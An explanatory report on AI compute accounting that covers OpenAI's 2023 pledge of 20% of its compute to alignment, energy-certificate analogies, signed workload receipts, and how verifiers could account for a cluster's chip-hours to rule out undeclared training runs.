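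The table shows what these readings imply, assuming OpenAI's compute was 100 units in the first year and tripled each year after, in line with You's figure for its spending. Chips also tend to deliver more computation per dollar over time, so the real shares probably shrink faster.

| Year from July 2023 | OpenAI's total | 20% every year | 5% every year | Mostly in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
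| First | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| Second | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Third | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 17 (0.6%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) | 20 (0.5%) |

Even on the most generous reading of its wording, OpenAI's promise comes to about 2% of the computing power the company would use over the four years. Many people thought it had promised a fifth.

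By most accounts, the team didn't get that either. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that its allocation never came close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions. The *New Yorker* later found, according to Tech Brew, that the team received about 1–2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

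An allocation of 1–2% breaks the pledge if OpenAI meant 20% or 5% a year. If it meant to deliver most of the compute in the final year, which ends in July 2027, 1–2% was on schedule. OpenAI could then meet its promise with less than 1% of that year's computing. It wouldn't need the disbanded team, because in its announcement OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem and expected "many teams" to contribute. The wording allows this reading, though it is strained and hardly what the researchers who joined the team had in mind.

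The pledge is also unclear about additionality. OpenAI said the new team's work would be in addition to existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer, which rules out relabelling those efforts as the new team's work. However, members of its previous alignment team were joining the new one, and the computing they already used could presumably count towards the 20%. Without a figure for the computing used in alignment research before July 2023, outsiders cannot tell how much of the promised amount would have been new.

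The refusals suggest that chips were scarce and that other teams wanted them, so actually providing the 20% would have forced OpenAI to give something up. Providing old chips that nobody else wanted would be more like buying a certificate that costs almost nothing.

### Terms that could have been checked

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. A fifth of them, running for a 91-day quarter, would supply about 43.7 million chip-hours. If alignment researchers had used 2 million in the quarter before (both inputs are invented), the central sentence of a checkable pledge could read:

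*In every quarter from July 2023 to June 2027, OpenAI will use at least 43.7 million chip-hours on alignment research as defined in the annex, compared with 2 million in the second quarter of 2023.*

The other terms would need to cover what the original left open:

| Term | OpenAI's wording | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Compute "secured to date" | A count of chips by type, with those in use and those on order listed separately |
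| Schedule | "Over the next four years" | A minimum for each quarter, which OpenAI cannot postpone |
| Eligible work | Solving "superintelligence alignment" | A definition with borderline examples, and a separate line for work that also improves capabilities |
| Starting point | None | Earlier use, under the same definition |
| Hardware | None | Chips as new as those for capability research, or a discount for older ones |
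| Source of the chips | None | The change in every other part of the compute budget |
| Evidence | None | Quarterly figures, including refused requests, and an auditor who inspects a sample of jobs |

The definition of capability research would be the hardest part to agree on. Dean and Larsen would count computing as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. This leaves little room for relabelling capability research as safety work, but it could also exclude work honestly meant for safety. In 2023, OpenAI's stated goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Much of the work on such a system would surely improve capabilities, so a strict auditor might not count a large part of it as safety work. Reporting work with both effects on a separate line would let readers see how much computing the choice of definition affects.

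An auditor would also need to be fairly precise. Dean and Larsen believe that, with extra checks, an audit could limit the error to about 6% even if the company tried hard to mislead the auditor. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, the error is small compared with a capability share of 66% but larger than the 4% that goes to other research in their example.

These terms would show whether safety computing had increased, but not whether the pledge caused the increase. OpenAI might have expanded alignment research anyway as its models improved. The best available guide to what it would have done without the pledge is probably its own budget from before the announcement, since OpenAI already set allocations every quarter and could have given an auditor a copy. A company that knew a pledge was coming could first lower the amount it planned for safety, so the budget would have to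 date from well before anyone proposed the pledge.

### Publishing a share without knowing its effect

Developers now publish a little more. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If research and development still took about 60% of Anthropic's computing, as Epoch AI tentatively estimated for 2025, safety work took between 3% and 4% of the total. The estimate covers a single week, which Anthropic chose afterwards and which may not be typical.

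OpenAI's latest figure is also 20%, but it measures something different from the 2023 pledge. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that watching models more closely after the July incident added about 20%, on average, to the compute for some parts of training. The 2023 pledge was a share of the company's computing, and it was for research rather than monitoring. Comparing Anthropic's 6% with OpenAI's 20% therefore does not show which company does more for safety.

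Shares like these are useful even before anyone can show what they achieve, because the GHG Protocol's defence of inventories applies at least as well to compute. Any estimate of a counterfactual depends on assumptions that the company can choose to suit itself, as the hydrogen studies show, whereas a verifier can check an attributional figure against records. Readers could also compare developers that used the same definitions, and a regular series would supply the baseline for later claims of change. If OpenAI had published quarterly figures from 2022 onwards, the argument over its pledge would have been much shorter.

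Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* takes roughly this approach. The company presents its figures as a snapshot, expects them to change if developers agree to slow down together, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with such evaluators by November.

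Scope 2 inventories became misleading when companies turned them into targets and met those targets in the cheapest way the rules allowed. A safety share could become misleading too if a law or public ranking rewarded a high number, because relabelling a job is easier than giving up chips. The figure is probably most reliable while little depends on it, so developers would do well to start publishing it before anyone sets a minimum.

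## Certificates, receipts and what may be traded or netted

A developer that publishes its safety share, or promises to keep its training runs below a limit, needs records that outsiders can check. Energy attribute certificates, which registries have tracked for years, are an imperfect model for these records because they exist so that one company can sell a clean-energy claim to another. The record of a training run is useful only while it stays attached to that run.

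### Why one certificate is as good as another

Certificates are easy to trade because they leave out most of what distinguishes one megawatt-hour from another. Each certificate covers one megawatt-hour, whether the plant generated it at noon in July or on a January night. Certificates can also be sold separately from the electricity, so the buyer doesn't have to be near the plant. Registries record which certificates have been retired and can no longer be sold.

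According to the Center for Resource Solutions' *Accounting for Transacted Timestamped Information* (2025), most certificates state only the month or quarter of generation, and companies trade them on an annual basis. Under annual matching, any certificate from the right year and market counts, so a buyer has little reason not to choose the cheapest.

### Double counting and the residual mix

Retiring a certificate stops a second company from using it, but people who never bought one can still claim the same electricity. Suppose an island generates and uses 100 MWh, all of it from hydropower, and sells certificates for 80 MWh to companies abroad. If the islanders still say that they run entirely on hydropower, they and the companies have together claimed 180 MWh from dams that produced 100.

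The residual mix is meant to prevent this. Islanders without certificates may claim only the 20 MWh of hydropower that nobody bought. For the other 80 MWh, they take on the sources that the foreign buyers gave up in exchange, which may well be coal and gas. The Association of Issuing Bodies (AIB) manages Europe's certificate system, and its *European Residual Mixes* (2026) reports this calculation for 34 countries. The AIB pools the surplus from countries that import certificates and uses it to fill the gaps in countries that export them. In 2025 the pool was 66.9% fossil.

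Iceland generated 99.98% of its electricity from renewable sources that year, yet its residual mix was 64.6% fossil. Customers there used about 13.9 TWh without certificates. Iceland had exported so many certificates that AIB had to fill 13.4 TWh of this from the pool. The residual mix assigns 452 grams of carbon dioxide to each kilowatt-hour used in Iceland without a certificate, though generating it emits 0.2 grams. Similarly, Norway's generation was 98.8% renewable, but its residual mix was 62.2% fossil.

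Some large Icelandic customers kept claiming to use renewable power while producers exported most of the certificates. In April 2023 the Association of Issuing Bodies (AIB, 2023) suspended exports of Icelandic certificates over such claims. It lifted the ban that June on condition that the double counting be assessed, according to *Assessing Iceland's Guarantees of Origin* (2023) by Orkustofnun, the Icelandic energy authority. AIB later lifted the ban permanently. In *AIB permanently lifts ban on Icelandic Guarantees of Origin (GO) certificates*, the Icelandic power producer Landsvirkjun agreed that wrongful claims must be avoided but complained that the market was badly governed and that a ban could do a company serious financial harm.

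The residual mix can subtract only the claims that the Association of Issuing Bodies (AIB) knows about. *AIB publishes Residual Mix for 2025* (2026) reports that certificates and other certified systems covered 1,530 TWh in 2025, nearly half of European consumption. A company that bases its claim on a private contract, without certificates, may be claiming power that the residual mix also assigns to other consumers. The residual mix is also calculated annually. Hourly claims would presumably need one for every hour, because unclaimed electricity contains far more solar power at noon than at midnight.

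### Adding the hour

A granular certificate states the hour in which the plant generated the electricity, and it can cover as little as one watt-hour. Project-Origin's *Granular Certificate* describes a design in which a header holds the period, the grid area and the plant, and nobody can change it after issue. The quantity is recorded in separate slices, each tied to its owner's cryptographic key, so an owner can sell part of an hour's output without changing the header.

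The timestamp is meant to make certificates less interchangeable. A data centre that is short of clean power at 8 p.m. can't use a certificate from noon. Buyers have to sell certificates from their surplus hours and look for ones from scarce hours. The Center for Resource Solutions reports that only a small group of companies, brokers and platforms trades this way so far.

Splitting an ordinary monthly batch of certificates by the hour can bring back double counting. Suppose five buyers share a wind farm's output. If each gets a fifth of every hour's output, their claims can't add up to more than the wind farm produced in that hour. But if they pick their own hours, the first to choose will take the hours when clean power is scarce, and two buyers may claim the same output because there is no standard way to record which hours have been taken.

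Registries handle hourly data in different ways. As of February 2026, the North American Renewables registry had issued 13 million hourly certificates, which owners can trade freely. The registry for PJM, a grid region in the eastern United States, turns monthly certificates into hourly ones only when the owner retires them. M-RETS, in the Midwest, attaches hourly data to monthly batches and accepts an hourly claim only if nobody has split the batch. New England's registry keeps an hourly ledger and checks each transfer against the generation still uncommitted. Denmark's national registry issues hourly certificates directly from meter data.

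Google has been involved from early on, and the North American Renewables programme began in 2022 as a collaboration with it. More recently, the software firm Flexidao retired Google's monthly certificates, linked them to each project's meter readings and returned hourly certificates that an auditor could check. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026), Google's own account of 19 November 2026, describes the company as tracking its clean energy by the hour with granular certificates and now scaling up their use.

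### Certificates that pass through a battery

Ordinary certificates ignore storage. Energy Track and Trace (2022), a European project on granular certificates, points out that under annual matching it makes no difference that a battery absorbed solar power at noon and released it in the evening. Hourly matching requires someone to track the certificate through the battery.

Under the Association of Issuing Bodies' *EECS Rules Fact Sheet 23* (2026), the registry cancels certificates for electricity that goes into storage and issues new ones for what comes out, which must allow for losses. If a battery returns 85% of its charge, certificates for 100 MWh are replaced by certificates for 85 MWh. The rules accept either measured losses or the manufacturer's specifications, which will probably understate the losses of an ageing battery.

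The rules also offer several ways to decide which electricity left the battery. Suppose a battery takes in 60 MWh of solar power and then 40 MWh of gas power, in a country that issues certificates for both, and releases 50 MWh in the evening. Ignoring losses, all 50 MWh count as solar if the first electricity in is the first out, 10 if the last in is the first out, and 30 if the registry uses a weighted average. The rules also include a code for letting the operator decide. The certificate has a field for the method, so a careful buyer can see which one was used, but recording the original time of generation is optional.

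*Google-backed pilot demonstrates hourly carbon accounting for US BESS using granular certificates* (Bonner, 2026) describes a three-month American trial sponsored by Google. Google already owned certificates for midday solar power and paid to have two batteries from the developer esVolta shift those certificates to evening hours, when Google was short of clean electricity. Google didn't rent the batteries, and their operator could still respond to electricity prices and grid emergencies. The software company Quintrace checked every hour against a published standard for granular certificates, and another firm managed the registry accounts to prevent double counting.

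The batteries charged and discharged 9.2 GWh in the agreed windows. Their combined capacity is 680 MWh, so this is at most 14 full cycles in about 90 days. The trial shows that the bookkeeping works at a modest scale. It doesn't show that the batteries reduced emissions, and they may not have, since the simulated Californian battery raised actual emissions while cutting its owner's calculated footprint.

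### From a training job to a receipt

A workload receipt is a record of what ran, on which chips, when, and how much computation it used. There is no standard format yet. The steps below combine elements of several designs with ordinary cryptographic practice. They use the example of a developer that pre-trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 117 days, using 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

1. The verifier sends a long random number that it has never used before.
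2. Before the job starts, trusted software or a separate processor records the starting checkpoint, the training code, the identity of each chip and the time.
3. While the job runs, the same software or processor counts the operations, with a separate count for each number format.
4. At the end, it calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the finished model file, the code and the data.
5. It puts the hashes, counts, times, chip identities and random number into one document and signs this with a private key.
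6. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key and confirms that the random number is the one it sent.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one parameter of a model produces a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody can, in practice, construct a second file with the same hash. A verifier can therefore hold a model's hash without seeing the model. Hashing alone doesn't hide a short entry such as the batch size, because anyone can hash every plausible value and see which result matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the entry before hashing it.

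The random number stops the developer from handing in an old receipt. Last month's receipt contains last month's number, and changing it would invalidate the signature. The verifier also knows, without trusting the developer's clock, that the receipt was signed after the number was sent and before the receipt arrived. This dates the signature rather than the computation, so the signing software must include only work it has observed since receiving the number. For a 117-day job, the verifier could send a new number every day and collect a chain of daily receipts.

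Chip identities allow a check that resembles retirement in an energy registry. If two receipts list the same chip in the same hour, either the jobs shared the chip or somebody has counted it twice. The check would also help with a safety pledge, where a developer and a university it supports might both report the same chip-hours as their own contribution.

The hash of the finished file ties the receipt to a particular model. If the developer then applies reinforcement learning, the next receipt begins with that hash, and the chain of receipts gives the model's cumulative compute. A verifier who later gets access to the released model can hash it and look for the matching receipt. Even a harmless change to the model breaks this link, so a developer that compresses the model before serving it needs a receipt for the compression too.

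In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose signed records of this kind and call them "non-transferable", because each record applies only to the exact file whose hash it contains. The fields they list include the data, code, settings, chip type, start and end times, and the hash of the output, but not the number of chips or operations. The amount of computation hardly matters for their purpose, which is to keep malicious or altered models out of a company's systems. A receipt for checking a compute limit would have to add both counts.

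### Three ways to produce one

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second "guarantee processor" that can see the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the private key, so the chip could no longer sign anything. Guarantee processors on many chips could combine their records into a statement such as "this model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP" without revealing the exact figure. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, some version should be feasible, but early ones may have to compromise on security and on how complex the rules they support can be.

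Another approach relies on security features inside the AI chip. Secure boot lets the chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing protects data while the chip is processing it. Trusted system software could then log what the chip does and sign a certificate for each workload. Some of these features are already common, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. However, researchers still have to work out how to identify a workload that the operator has disguised. Rival states would also need to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and might have to replace chips that turned out to be insecure.

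Signed software attestations need no special hardware. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a working example built at Ghent University. A developer uploads a model, data and settings to a training platform but cannot run its own code there. The platform trains the model in a locked-down container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record of the whole job. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

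AIBoMGen is not yet ready for large-scale AI. Vandendriessche and colleagues tested it on one consumer graphics card, and it handles only simple classification and regression tasks. It also depends on a neutral platform. A cloud provider might serve as one for its customers, but a developer that trains in its own data centre would be signing its own receipts. Researchers at a large laboratory change their training code constantly, so they would probably not accept a fixed set of approved workflows.

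| Design | Status | What signs the receipt | What it can keep confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposed | A processor sealed in with the AI chip | The model, data, code and exact FLOP |
| Trusted system software | Some chip features exist, but reliable receipts for large workloads do not | Security features in the chip | The model, data and code, if the analysis of the logs is itself confidential |
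| AIBoMGen | A working proof of concept | The training platform | The data and model files, from outsiders but not from the platform |

A few prototypes combine software records with protected hardware. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe AICert, which ties a model's settings, data and final parameters to measurements that a security chip takes when the computer starts. AICert supports fine-tuning in one predefined environment and reveals little about what happens while the job runs. Vandendriessche and colleagues would like to add protected hardware to AIBoMGen, partly so that developers could run more of their own code.

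### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the document and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the document is true. If the counting software skips every second operation, the receipt will show half the real FLOP and its signature will still be valid.

According to AIBoMGen's threat analysis, the platform detects changes to a file after training, but it will sign a record of biased or poisoned data as long as the format is correct. An attacker who breaks out of the container might also corrupt the process that the record is supposed to describe, and someone who steals the private key can sign anything. The sealed enclosure in the hardware proposal is meant to protect both the key and the measurement, but the verifier then has to trust whoever built the enclosure.

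Energy certificates have the same weakness in principle, because a registry records whatever figure it receives, but the figure is usually accurate. The Center for Resource Solutions notes that American grid operators already collect detailed meter data to settle payments between buyers and sellers. If a wind farm overstated its output, a buyer would be paying for electricity that never arrived. No customer pays based on the operation counter in a developer's own data centre, so a verifier would want a separate measurement, such as the site's power use.

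### Tonnes add up, models do not

Even if every receipt is accurate, a verifier still has to decide which ones may be added together or offset against each other. This decision is easy for carbon dioxide. Suppose two companies may each emit 100 tonnes. If one emits 50 and sells its spare allowance to the other, which emits 150, the atmosphere still receives 200 tonnes, and the company that can cut emissions more cheaply makes the cuts.

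Suppose a treaty limits every training run to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A laboratory whose largest run took 10²⁵ FLOP sells its unused 4 × 10²⁵ to a competitor, which then carries out a run of 9 × 10²⁵. The two runs average 5 × 10²⁵, but the competitor's model used almost twice the permitted training compute, which the treaty was supposed to prevent. Averaging within a company fails in the same way, since one run of 10²⁶ FLOP and nine of 10²⁴ average about 1.1 × 10²⁵, well under the limit, even though the largest run is twice the limit.

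Ten training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP don't produce what one run of 10²⁶ does. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens, while 10²⁶ is enough for about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Ten of the smaller models can serve more customers, but each has about a third as many parameters and is trained on about a third as much text. A developer could try to merge them, in which case the rules for merged models would determine the total compute.

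Receipts should therefore be added together across a model's history but not across unrelated models, and using less compute elsewhere in the company should not reduce a model's total. For checking that a model stayed under a compute ceiling, the chain of hashes is as important as the FLOP count, because a developer that could break the chain could present one large run as several small ones.

Trading could make sense for other goals. A treaty that capped a country's total AI computation to slow research as a whole might let laboratories trade their shares, because the total is what matters. A safety pledge also concerns a total, so a developer might reasonably meet part of it by paying for chips at a university. The developer and the university would need a shared registry in which only one of them could claim each chip-hour.

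### Converting chips and number formats

Adding hours from different chips requires an exchange rate. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, against 312 trillion for its predecessor, the A100. At those peak rates, an hour on an H100 equals about 3.2 hours on an A100. If OpenAI had promised alignment researchers 43.7 million chip-hours a quarter, as in the earlier example, and supplied A100s, the researchers would have received the equivalent of about 13.8 million H100-hours.

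Peak rates are only a rough guide to training speed, because memory and the connections between chips also affect it. An exchange rate based on peak rates would treat the H800 and the H100 as equal, even for a large job that the H800's slower connections slow down. Counting the operations the chips performed avoids this problem, provided the counter is trustworthy.

An H100 can perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, which raises the question of how to count operations in different formats. Every operation could count equally, or operations could be weighted by the length of the numbers, so that an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. American export controls use a similar weighting to rate chips. They multiply operations per second by bit length, which gives an H100 almost the same score in either format.

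A run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations exceeds a legal limit of 10²⁶ if all operations count equally, but not if each 8-bit operation counts as half, which brings the total to 8 × 10²⁵. Counting them equally is probably better for a ceiling, because the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token doesn't depend on the format, and a developer that gets nearly the same model from 8-bit training shouldn't be allowed more operations for it. Weighting makes more sense for comparing the capacity of chips, as the export rules do. If receipts list the operations in each format separately, a verifier can apply either rule.

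Whether a verifier should overestimate or underestimate computing depends on the claim. If a developer says it stayed below a limit, a verifier who has only chip-hours should assume the chips used the fastest number format they support. That assumption would give far too much credit to a developer who says it supplied at least a certain amount of computing for safety research, so in that case the verifier should count only measured operations.

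## Proving that no large training run was left out

Suppose a developer provides accurate receipts for every job it declares, and the largest declared model took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To rule out an undeclared run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a verifier still has to determine how much computing the developer could have done and account for nearly all of it.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country's nuclear declaration is both correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, adapts this distinction to compute. A declaration is correct if the declared jobs ran as stated. It is complete if the known chips ran no other large jobs and there are no large groups of unknown chips.

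These claims need different evidence. Re-running a declared job can expose a false receipt, but it can't reveal a job that has no receipt. Counting chips doesn't show what they computed. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will target the weakest check, so the whole system is only about as good as that check. Small evasions can also add up. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, an operator might do 6 × 10²⁴ in unexplained hours at a declared site and another 6 × 10²⁴ on hidden chips. Each amount is within the limit, but the total exceeds it. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a stricter threshold for each check, such as half the overall limit.

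In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early design for such a system, which would rule out a forbidden run partly by identifying the runs that had taken place. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model parameters in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and ask for the transcript that matched each saved copy. A copy with no matching transcript would expose an undeclared run. If a hidden run used 1,000 chips in a cluster of 20,000, checking 59 random chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

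Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. He acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his design needs. His design would miss training runs small enough to fit on those chips.

### Compute accounting, step by step

Later proposals mostly rely on compute accounting. For a cluster of 20,000 H100s over one year, it would work like this:

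1. Inspectors count the chips and record their serial numbers.
2. The verifier establishes the total chip-hours. If every chip was available all year, that is 20,000 × 8,760, or 175.2 million.
3. The verifier matches receipts to those chip-hours and counts each hour only once.
4. It re-runs a random sample of the declared work on hardware it trusts.
5. It calculates the largest training run that could fit into the hours left over.

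Counting the chips is the easiest step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, estimates that inspectors could be checking chips by their identifiers within a year, with cameras to show that nobody removes or swaps them afterwards. For the second step, Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the equipment that feeds each server. Cloud providers also have usage records, which they already use for billing and fraud detection, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer can rent from several providers, so the verifier would have to add their records together. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report each customer's total FLOP to the US export-control bureau twice a year, which would make this easier.

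In the third step, the verifier shouldn't simply accept the hours written on a receipt. An operator could run a declared job slowly and use the spare capacity for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore describe giving credit only for the hours that the work would have needed if the operator had run it efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × best plausible utilisation)

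The developer's pre-training run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP took 117 days on the whole cluster, or 56.2 million chip-hours, at 40% utilisation. If the verifier thinks a skilled team could have reached 50%, it credits the run with only 44.9 million. The other 11.2 million chip-hours, more than 6% of the year's total, remain unexplained even though the developer was honest.

Baker and colleagues recognise this risk of false alarms. They suggest using a utilisation rate that good engineers achieve in practice and helping less efficient operators to reach it, perhaps with compensation.

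### How much must be explained

Suppose that, after all this, the verifier has explained 95% of the year's chip-hours. The remaining 8.76 million could hold:

8.76 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The unexplained 5% of the cluster's time is equivalent to 1,000 chips running all year, or the whole cluster running for 18 days. A training run using that much compute would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Explaining the other 95% therefore does not show that the cluster's owner trained no undeclared model above the threshold.

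The share that has to be explained depends on the limit and on the cluster's total capacity:

share explained > 1 − limit / FLOP the cluster could perform in the period

| Limit on a hidden run | Share to explain at 40% utilisation, 16-bit | Share to explain at the 8-bit peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 99.6% | 99.92% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 96% | 99.2% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 80% | 96% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 60% | 92% |

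No real training run reaches the peak rate, but some do better than 40%, so a sensible requirement lies somewhere between the two columns.

The table also assumes that a hidden run starts from scratch. The developer could instead use the unexplained hours to continue training a model it has declared. Its largest model already took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so if the limit is 10²⁶, another 2 × 10²⁵ would reach it. At 40% utilisation, the verifier would have to explain 92% of the chip-hours rather than 60%. A run can also span two accounting years, in which case the unexplained hours from both years count towards the limit.

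Larger fleets make the task much harder. SpaceXAI had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, a verifier would have to account for 98.7% of that fleet's chip-hours over a year to exclude a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP. For OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents, the verifier would have to account for 99.5%, or 99.95% to exclude a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Present methods probably cannot reach 99.95%. If companies keep adding chips and the limit stays the same, the accounting will have to become more exact every year.

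Keeping some chips in the small, slowly connected groups that Scher and Thiergart suggest would relax the requirement, because those chips could be left out of the calculation. A group might have about 128 chips and just enough bandwidth to answer text questions. Even at the 8-bit peak rate, 128 H100s could perform only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. However, these chips may be unable to serve images or video, and the limits may stop working if training practices change.

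### Re-running a sample

A receipt accounts for chip-hours only if it is true. To test receipts, the verifier and the operator would need a small cluster that both trust. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and secures the chips, while the operator controls what information leaves the cluster. The verifier picks a stretch of training at random, reruns it from the checkpoint before it, and checks whether the result matches the checkpoint after it.

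The sample can be small. If a share *p* of the records is false, checking *k* of them at random finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to its own spot checks. To hide 10²⁵ FLOP behind false receipts, the operator of the 20,000-chip cluster would have to falsify about 4% of the year's chip-hours. If the verifier divides the year into pieces of 1,000 chip-hours, checking 74 of them gives a 95% chance of catching a false one and would take about six days on 512 H100s. For a fleet of OpenAI's size, 10²⁵ FLOP would be a much smaller share of the total, so the verifier would need to check about 6,500 pieces.

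This arithmetic holds only if every re-run gives a clear answer, which is doubtful. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different sum. *OVIG* (2026) explains that bit-for-bit repetition is hard to achieve in training systems optimised for speed. Its method compares gradients, the calculated adjustments to a model's parameters, and allows for the discrepancies that ordinary hardware differences produce. The verifier then has to set the tolerance low enough to catch a forgery.

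*Training Witnesses* combines occasional re-runs with quick tests of how the model behaves at different points in training. Its experiments covered language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the largest of which is about 1/200 the size of Llama 3.1 405B. *ReplayAudit* (2026) covers fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model a little further, and studies whether sealed records of the model's errors and the size of each update can help an auditor choose which intervals to re-run. However, the auditor can see the model's internal state, which a frontier developer would be reluctant to allow.

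The verifier may also want to avoid using the same make of chip as the operator, in case someone has tampered with the design. *ReplayAudit* cites Hawkeye, a system that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia's GPUs on an ordinary processor. This could settle disputes over a few calculations, but it would be impractical for whole stretches of training, since an expert Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead of emulating AI chips at around 10,000-fold.

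A job can also pass a re-run even if it used less computing than the operator declared. For example, an operator might declare that a large model answered a million questions when the operator had found a way to predict the answers with less computing. Baker and colleagues would also ask for the calculation's intermediate results, which are harder to predict.

### Should unexplained hours count as training?

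In carbon accounts, a gap in the records can raise the emissions a company has to report. The GHG Protocol's draft revision includes a fossil-based default rate for unmatched electricity where no residual mix is available. If the West Virginia data centre failed to match 5,000 MWh and the default was 900 kg per MWh, its market-based total would rise by 4,500 tonnes. This gives the company a good reason to keep better records, without anyone having to accuse it of buying coal power.

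A similar default for compute would be to assume that unexplained chip-hours went into training the developer's largest model. In the example, 95% of the developer's hours are explained. Adding the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the unexplained hours to the largest model's 8 × 10²⁵, the developer could claim only that no model took more than 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Better records would lower this limit. Baker and colleagues mention a related presumption in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

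Clean-energy matching is no longer a good guide when the compute figure decides whether a developer has broken a rule. An unmatched megawatt-hour adds a little to a carbon total, but an unexplained chip-hour may not matter at all or may put an honest operator over a legal limit.

Faults alone could leave enough chip time unaccounted for to look like a large secret training run. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from this that a fault occurs about once in 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a 20,000-chip cluster would have about 3,500 faults a year. If each fault disabled an eight-chip server for a day, the operator would lose only 0.4% of its chip-hours. But if each fault stopped a job on the whole cluster for ten minutes, the loss would be 6.7%. If unaccounted time is presumed to be training, that loss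 would count as 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of secret training, well above the EU threshold. Chips left idle at night for lack of customers would add to the total.

An operator should therefore be able to rebut the presumption with evidence that the chips were idle or busy with something else. Power readings could help, since a chip that is switched off draws no power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) also found in simulations that a facility's meter can usually distinguish training from inference. Without that option, operators might run pointless declared jobs to collect receipts, which would waste electricity and make the records less informative.

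The presumption seems reasonable for a claim that a developer publishes voluntarily, because it only makes the developer state a higher upper bound. It is also a fair reason to start an investigation, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and only later demand more intrusive access. In extreme cases, it could ask the operator to switch off its clusters during the investigation.

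### Fingerprinting the traffic

Another approach is meant to stop the product of a hidden run from leaving the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues would put taps on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. The taps hash everything that passes and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. The verifier later picks some hashes, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which can re-run the declared work to check whether it produced that traffic.

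An operator could still train a secret model inside the cluster, but would struggle to get it out. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters copy the light in a cable, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends without being able to change it.

The weak point is the ordinary output of AI models. Small rounding differences mean that a verifier has to accept slightly different answers to the same question, and an operator could hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak this way. For 200,000 chips serving customers at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. A cluster of 20,000 chips would leak at a tenth of that rate and need about 23 days. Exactly repeatable inference would largely prevent such leaks, and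 they cite DeepSeek's work as evidence that developers can achieve it at scale.

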